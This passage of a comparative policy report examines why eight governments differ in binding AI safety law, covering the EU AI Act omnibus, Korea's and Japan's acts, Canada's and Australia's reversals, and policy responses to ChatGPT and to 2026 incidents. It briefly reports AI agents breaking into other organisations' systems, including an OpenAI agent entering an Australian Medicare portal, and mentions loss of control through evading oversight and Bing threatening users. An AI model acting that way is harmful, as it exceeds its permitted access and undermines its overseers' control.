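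A federal law could still override the state laws while keeping what they require. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's later revisions would spare stricter state laws, but both versions would put the threshold in federal law. Passing the July version could remove some of the duties California imposes on developers, but the idea of a threshold would still be more secure than before.

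### The EU reopens the AI Act

A European statute should be much harder to undo than an American executive order, and the core of the AI Act has survived. But the EU amended the Act less than two years after it came into force. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a bill that changes several rules at once), took effect on 27 July 2026, National Law Review reported that month.

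| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Kept; bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material added from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Kept |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Kept |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
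| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Union therefore postponed the rules on how people use AI but kept the duties on models. Most of the safety ideas in this report concern models, so the omnibus is mainly evidence that those ideas have lasted.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which was less than the companies had asked for.

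The Commission's stated reason was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would follow to comply, and that some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. It wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table.

Tsebelis's theory can explain why so many players agreed to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. If they had done nothing, companies would have had to obey the rules from 2 August 2026 without knowing how. A government that disliked the rules would welcome a delay, and one that supported them might prefer rules that worked in 2027 to rules that failed in 2026. A postponement could therefore be better than existing policy for almost every player, although a repeal could not. The omnibus took effect six days before the deadline, about eight months after the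 Commission proposed it, whereas the Act itself had taken more than three years.

The Commission's monopoly on proposals again let it control when reform could begin. Capoccia argues that people who control the timing of reform can protect an institution by waiting until public interest in changing it has faded. The Commission did roughly this in July 2025, when it refused the pause, but it used the same power to start a reform in November. Such protection lasts only as long as the body that controls the agenda wants to provide it. By 2025 the Commission was giving more weight to competitiveness, after a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation for part of Europe's weak growth.

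The main rival explanation is pressure from companies and the American government. Industry got much of what it wanted, and in July the Commission was still refusing to delay even though the standards were already late. But companies had asked for relief on both sets of rules and got it on only one. The practical argument for delay did not apply to general-purpose models, which already had a finished code of practice signed by several leading developers. This pattern fits the missing standards better than lobbying alone. The timing may also explain it, because the duties on models had been in force for three months by November, and it is harder to withdraw a duty that companies are already meeting than to postpone one that has not yet taken effect.

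The EU's rules for high-risk AI are now vulnerable in the same way as Obama's tax on health plans, because they have a distant start date, organised opponents and no one who has yet benefited from them. If the EU postpones them again before December 2027 even though the standards are ready, a lack of standards will no longer explain the delay.

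## Do institutions explain why countries differ on AI safety?

The European Union kept the AI Act's duties on providers of AI models when it postponed other parts of the law. Of the seven other governments in this table, only South Korea's had put comparable duties in a national statute by December 2026.

| | Form of government | Main veto players | First non-binding instrument | First binding duty on advanced models | Status in December 2026 |
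|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Presidential, federal | House, Senate, president | Company commitments, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 | Order revoked; voluntary federal testing; laws in three states |
| Britain | Parliamentary | Governing party | Taskforce, April 2023 | None | Testing institute; no government bill |
| European Union | Union of 27 states | Commission, Parliament, Council | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | AI Act, duties on models from August 2025 | In force; Commission can enforce |
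| China | One-party | Party leadership | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | None on severe harm; content rules from August 2023 | General law promised |
| South Korea | Presidential | National Assembly, president | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | In force; legislators seeking amendments |
| Japan | Parliamentary | Two chambers | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | None in the 2025 act | Act without penalties |
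| Canada | Parliamentary, federal | Two chambers | Voluntary code, September 2023 | None | 2022 bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | Parliamentary, federal | Two chambers | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | None | Government plans a bill for 2027 |

All eight governments first took up AI safety in non-binding form at nearly the same time. Britain acted first, announcing its taskforce only six months before all eight signed the Bletchley declaration on 1 November 2023. Presidential systems, parliamentary systems and a one-party state all took up the idea in that time, so there is little variation for institutions to explain. There is much more in the next column, which covers binding duties. The first came in 2023, and five governments still have none on severe harm.

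### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly had been considering AI bills since 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved one that would have let companies release products first and face regulation afterwards. Civil society groups objected, and the bill expired with the Assembly's term in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024. Twelve days earlier it had impeached the president, Yoon Suk Yeol, for declaring martial law. The opposition controlled the Assembly, but both main parties wanted the AI law.

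The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and requires companies to tell people when content comes from generative AI. Developers of the largest models must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and prepare for safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold for the largest models at 10^26 training operations, the same number as in Biden's revoked order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least a year.

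Legislators introduced nine amendments to the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). A conservative member wanted the state to designate and manage models that could endanger national security. A Democratic member wanted companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Other amendments would loosen the labelling rules.

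The government's AI strategy committee decided in November that ministries should normally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee also preferred clarifying companies' existing duties to adding new ones, except where misuse threatens people's lives or basic rights and current law cannot deal with it. Ten days later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, and that the law offered too little help to people harmed by an AI system acting on its own (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

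Japan passed its AI law faster, but the law requires much less of companies. The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025, and the upper house gave final approval on 28 May. The governing coalition had lost its majority in the lower house the previous October, so it needed opposition votes. The act creates an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, orders a national plan and lets the government investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. Companies have to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no penalties. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

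Korea and Japan would look the same in a count of AI laws. But Korea's act requires the risks of the largest models to be managed, while Japan's leaves such measures to voluntary guidelines.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's government proposed an AI law in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences. It was part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023, and a committee began hearing witnesses that September. In November the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems.

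The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all the government bills still before it. Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority, and the committee had spent much of its time on the privacy sections. Attaching a safety proposal to a larger bill helps when legislators badly want the rest, as with the AI Act, but here the rest slowed the safety proposal down. Mark Carney's government did not revive the proposal when it took office. In June 2025 his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

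Australia's government has changed course twice. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and three options for putting them into law (AMTIL, *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*). That November a Senate committee called for an AI law that would define general-purpose models as high-risk (TechRepublic, *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). The Labor Party won the May 2025 election easily, but Husic lost his ministry. In December his successor, Tim Ayres, published a national plan that shelved the guardrails. Johnson (2025) says in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that business wanted this.

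Australia's national plan left AI to existing regulators and gave a new AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no statutory powers. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing law first. AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson thought those laws were unsuited to AI agents and compared the plan to trying to "regulate drones with road rules".

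Seven months later, on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a speech at the University of Sydney that national AI standards would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (University of Sydney, 2026). White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called this a reversal of policy.

In September the government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November it announced that the standards would require frontier developers to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and respond to updated rules (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The announcement included no draft bill, threshold or start date.

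Albanese was prime minister throughout. Labor had the same lower-house majority in July 2026 as when it dropped the guardrails, and it lacked a Senate majority both times, so the rules for making a law cannot explain why the government dropped the guardrails or its later return to them.

### Four predictions

The institutional argument makes at least four predictions that these countries can help to test:

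| Prediction | Fits | Unclear or fits in part | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer veto players bring earlier law | United States, Canada, South Korea | Japan | Britain, China, European Union, Australia |
| Executive-led systems adopt and reverse policies sooner | United States, European Union, South Korea | Britain, China, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| Established expert bodies bring earlier entry | None | United States, European Union, China, South Korea | Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia |
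| Statutes outlast orders | United States, European Union | South Korea | China |

South Korea needed the approval of only one chamber and the president to pass a law, and it did so fairly early. The United States requires more approvals and has no federal law, while Canada's minority government could not get its bill out of committee. But in Britain and China, one party could have passed a law without anyone else's votes, and neither country did. Australia's government dropped its proposed guardrails before the Senate could block them.

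Eight cases are very few for such a test. If the two statutes with duties on advanced models were assigned at random to two of the eight governments, 15 of the 28 possible pairs would leave out both Britain and China. The actual result would therefore occur by chance more than half the time, so it is not evidence that concentrated power delays laws. The test could have supported the prediction if Britain and China had been the two with statutes, since chance would produce that result only once in 28 times.

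Tsebelis himself makes a weaker claim, that having few veto players only makes change possible. Britain's inaction is consistent with that, and so is the Korean vote, because the Assembly's parties agreed on the law even as they fought over the presidency. But anything a government with few veto players does is also consistent with the theory, so it explains little about Britain, China or Australia.

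The prediction about executives fits these cases better. Biden's order came and ended quickly, while the EU and Korean legislatures took longer and have kept the duties they placed on models. Britain and China also acted fast, but neither has reversed its main measures. Australia's executive dropped a proposal before putting it into effect. In Canada, a bill from Trudeau's own government died when he ended the parliamentary session for other reasons. Korea is a reason not to credit executives with too much, since its Assembly passed the law while the president was suspended from office.

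The effect of expert bodies is harder to test because nearly every government had one before ChatGPT, and a condition that most countries share can't explain why they differ. The EU appointed a group of AI experts in 2018, the United States created a national security commission on AI the same year, and Britain, Canada and China all set up advisory groups in 2019.

The testing institutes founded since 2023 vary more, but creating one is itself a way for AI safety ideas to enter policy. They have also appeared mostly in countries without binding duties, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. The plan that set up Australia's institute also dropped the guardrails. One possible reason is that an institute lets ministers show concern without imposing costs on companies. Another is that governments test first and legislate later. Australia's case supports the second explanation, because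 the government now intends to give its institute a role in enforcing a law.

Experts can also delay a safety idea. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt costly rules. Companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Demanding strong evidence too early can therefore prevent it from appearing. If Casper and colleagues are right, the standard of evidence that advisers apply is what matters, and a count of expert bodies would not capture it.

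There is little evidence yet on how long AI safety rules last. The reporting duty in Biden's order lasted just under a year from the date it was due to start. The EU's duties on models outlasted it in the summer of 2026, and Korea's act will do so in January 2027. China's generative AI measures have been in force since August 2023, longer than either statute, although ministries issued them without a vote in the legislature. China has had no change of governing party in that time, which suggests that American orders are short-lived mainly because the presidency changes hands between parties that disagree.

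### Two shocks

Two events each affected most governments at about the same time: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and companies' disclosures in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Comparing governments' responses to the same event removes some of the differences in timing that otherwise make countries harder to compare.

| | After ChatGPT | After the first disclosures of July 2026 |
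|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate hearing with OpenAI's head, May 2023; company commitments, July; executive order under a 1950 statute, October | Voluntary accord, September; Super Intelligence Force, October |
| Britain | White paper, March 2023; taskforce, April; summit, November | Review of a cybersecurity bill, October; cabinet committee, November |
| European Union | Parliament's position on foundation models, June 2023; AI Act passed, 2024 | Duties on models already in force |
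| China | Draft rules, April 2023; final rules in force, August | Framework for AI agents already issued in May |
| South Korea | Bill clears a subcommittee, February 2023; AI Basic Act passed, December 2024 | Amendment on high-risk models, August; superintelligence task force planned, November |
| Australia | Discussion paper, June 2023; proposed guardrails, September 2024 | Parliamentary committee's letter, October; duties and regulator announced, November |

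Binding rules came fastest where the executive could use existing powers. China's rules took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and Biden signed his order after 11 months. Korea's law passed after 25 months, and the EU's obligations for AI models applied after 32, although both legislatures had started work before ChatGPT's release. China and the United States have very different political systems, so whether a country used an executive rule or a statute seems to have mattered more for speed than whether it was a democracy or a one-party state.

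Privacy regulators were even faster. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It could act that quickly because it already had the legal power. This fits the Keynesian cases, where governments responded sooner if they could extend an existing programme. But the authority was worried about privacy and children's access, so its order is poor evidence of how governments respond to catastrophic risk.

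After the 2026 intrusions, governments could add to laws and bills they already had. Britain said it would look at how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regime. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would also explore covering loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. Korean legislators could amend the Basic Act, and the European Commission could already demand information from developers. Most of these governments had no such starting point in 2023.

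None of the six had passed a new national law in response to the intrusions by early December 2026, but less than five months had passed since the July disclosures. At the same point after ChatGPT's release, in April 2023, China had published only draft rules and Britain was about to announce its taskforce. It is too soon to say that governments responded more slowly to the intrusions than to ChatGPT.

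Some of the decisions also came before the intrusions were disclosed, so the intrusions cannot have prompted them. The Korean amendment on agents' powers dates from 25 June. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI's August report traced the attack to its own agents. Albanese had promised mandatory standards on 15 July, and OpenAI did not tell his government about the Medicare breach until September.

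The Medicare breach probably affected the policy that followed. Albanese called it "completely unacceptable", and his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). One recommendation was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. In October, a bipartisan parliamentary committee had urged the government to require independent safety audits and prompt incident reports (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). Drafts of the standards from before September would show whether they already included the new regulator and the reporting duty.

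Countries also experienced shocks of different sizes. An AI agent broke into an Australian government website, while Japan and Korea mostly learned of attacks on others. Australia's stronger response may be due more to that attack than to its institutions.

### Companies and competition

Governments might regulate less when they have leading AI companies to protect, but the evidence is mixed. The United States fits this pattern fairly well, as did France and Germany when they resisted the AI Act's rules on models. But California has more of these companies than anywhere else and still passed a law, and South Korea legislated while trying to build national champions. Australia has no frontier developer, yet it dropped its guardrails under pressure from domestic businesses, which feared the cost of rules on using AI as well as on making it.

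A country with no such companies also depends on foreign ones. In June 2026 the United States briefly restricted its most advanced models to American nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to Parliament. That dependence could make a government reluctant to offend Washington or more eager to set its own terms. The loss of access did not stop Albanese from announcing his mandatory standards the following month.

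Companies do not always oppose such rules. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents caused by their agents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The government had earlier refused them exemptions from copyright law for training models. Whether a country has AI companies explains less than which rules would cost those companies money and which local industries oppose the companies.

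International competition, unlike institutions, explains why several governments moved away from AI regulation in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January, Britain delayed its bill in February, Canada's new government played down regulation in June, the European Commission proposed postponing its high-risk rules in November, and Australia shelved its guardrails in December. All worried about falling behind, and several also worried about the Trump administration's reaction. A president, three parliamentary governments and the Commission would be unlikely to change direction together for domestic constitutional reasons.

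Each government also had its own reasons. Canada's bill died because of a crisis in the governing party, two weeks before Trump took office, and European standards bodies really were late. Competition can also be a convenient argument. The Trump administration cited the race with China when it resisted AI rules, yet Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 its Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

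Institutions are more helpful for explaining what survived the retreat. The EU's rules for AI models stayed in force, and Korea's act took effect on schedule in January 2026. Biden's order, Labour's promised bill and Australia's proposed guardrails had no statute to protect them.

### Public opinion and leaders

If voters' wishes explained the differences between countries, people in countries with strong rules should care more about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which was better. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because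 these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how each one affected people's choices.

People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that did not (roughly 56% against 44%). That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Of the three countries where it was strongest, only Germany is subject to a binding national or EU-wide law on frontier models.

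So opinion cannot explain why Britain and the United States lack such a law. The survey did not measure how much people cared, which might explain more, since politicians can ignore a mild preference on an issue that few voters think about. Its questions were about AI in the workplace, policing and war rather than the risks of frontier models, and it came before the 2026 intrusions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If politicians listen mainly to such people, that could help explain why policy lags behind general opinion.

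Individual leaders matter more for particular policy changes than for lasting differences between countries. Sunak called the Bletchley summit, and Australia dropped Husic's guardrails seven months after his removal. But Albanese was prime minister during both of Australia's reversals, so his convictions cannot explain them unless they changed too. Korea passed its act while it had no functioning president, and Japan's act survived the resignation of Shigeru Ishiba, the prime minister whose cabinet had proposed it.

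### Countries that copy one another

The eight governments did not make their decisions independently. Araujo and colleagues call the AI safety institute one of the first AI governance models, and perhaps the first, that different governments adopted in a similar form. By October 2024, five other jurisdictions had followed Britain and the United States in setting up similar bodies. Araujo and colleagues think the Bletchley process heavily influenced the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, while the EU's AI Office also had regulatory powers.

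Countries copying one another could explain why AI safety ideas entered their non-binding policies at around the same time in 2023. Copying explains less about binding laws, since Japan could have followed the EU's example and chose not to. Korea's threshold matches the number Biden used, but specialists had suggested that number before he used it, so Korea did not necessarily copy it from him.

Copying between countries also means that eight cases provide less evidence than eight independent ones would. If Japan founded an institute because Britain did, the two decisions are not fully independent, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it about a study comparing marriage customs. Adding more countries would not solve it if they also copied Britain.

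Countries' future laws may be even more closely linked. Australia's parliamentary committee recommended in its final report that outside evaluators should have "employee-like access" to frontier laboratories. It suggested that companies training models abroad could satisfy this through the international network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). An Australian duty would then depend partly on how much access the American and British institutes had.

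### What the comparative studies measure

Studies that compare countries' AI policies have measured different things. Guo and Zhang studied official vocabulary in China, the EU and the United States. They scored how much more often each pair of words appeared near each other than chance would predict, where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means the words always appear together.

In the EU texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was closest to "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability", and in the Chinese texts it was closest to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments mean different things by the word: the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. They attribute these differences to "institutional logics", meaning each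 government's settled habits of thought and practice.

The study's results are a good reason to be cautious about any count of safety policies. They are weaker evidence that institutions caused the differences between countries, because the study infers each country's logic from the same kind of text that the logic is meant to explain. The American texts also include Biden's executive order, which was no longer in force by the end of the period they cover.

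Casper and colleagues instead listed 15 policy goals that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They compared policies in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and found considerable room for improvement in all seven. Their approach captures parts of a policy that counting laws would miss, but they did not examine why some governments had done more than others.

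The choice of measure decides which government looks like the leader:

| What counts as the safety measure | First of the eight |
|---|---|
| A public body to test advanced models | Britain, 2023 |
| Binding rules for public generative AI services | China, August 2023 |
| A binding order for frontier developers to report their tests | United States, October 2023 |
| A statute with duties on the most powerful models | European Union, 2024 |

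Each of these answers suits a different theory. Someone who thinks executives act fastest can cite either of the middle two rows. Anyone who expected an EU law to come last, because many parties had to approve it, has to explain the bottom row.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide annual sales, so a company with $10 billion in sales could owe $300 million. The same company could owe about $20,000 under Korea's act. If we counted only laws with penalties large enough to worry such a company, the EU would be the only one of the eight with a qualifying national or EU-wide law.
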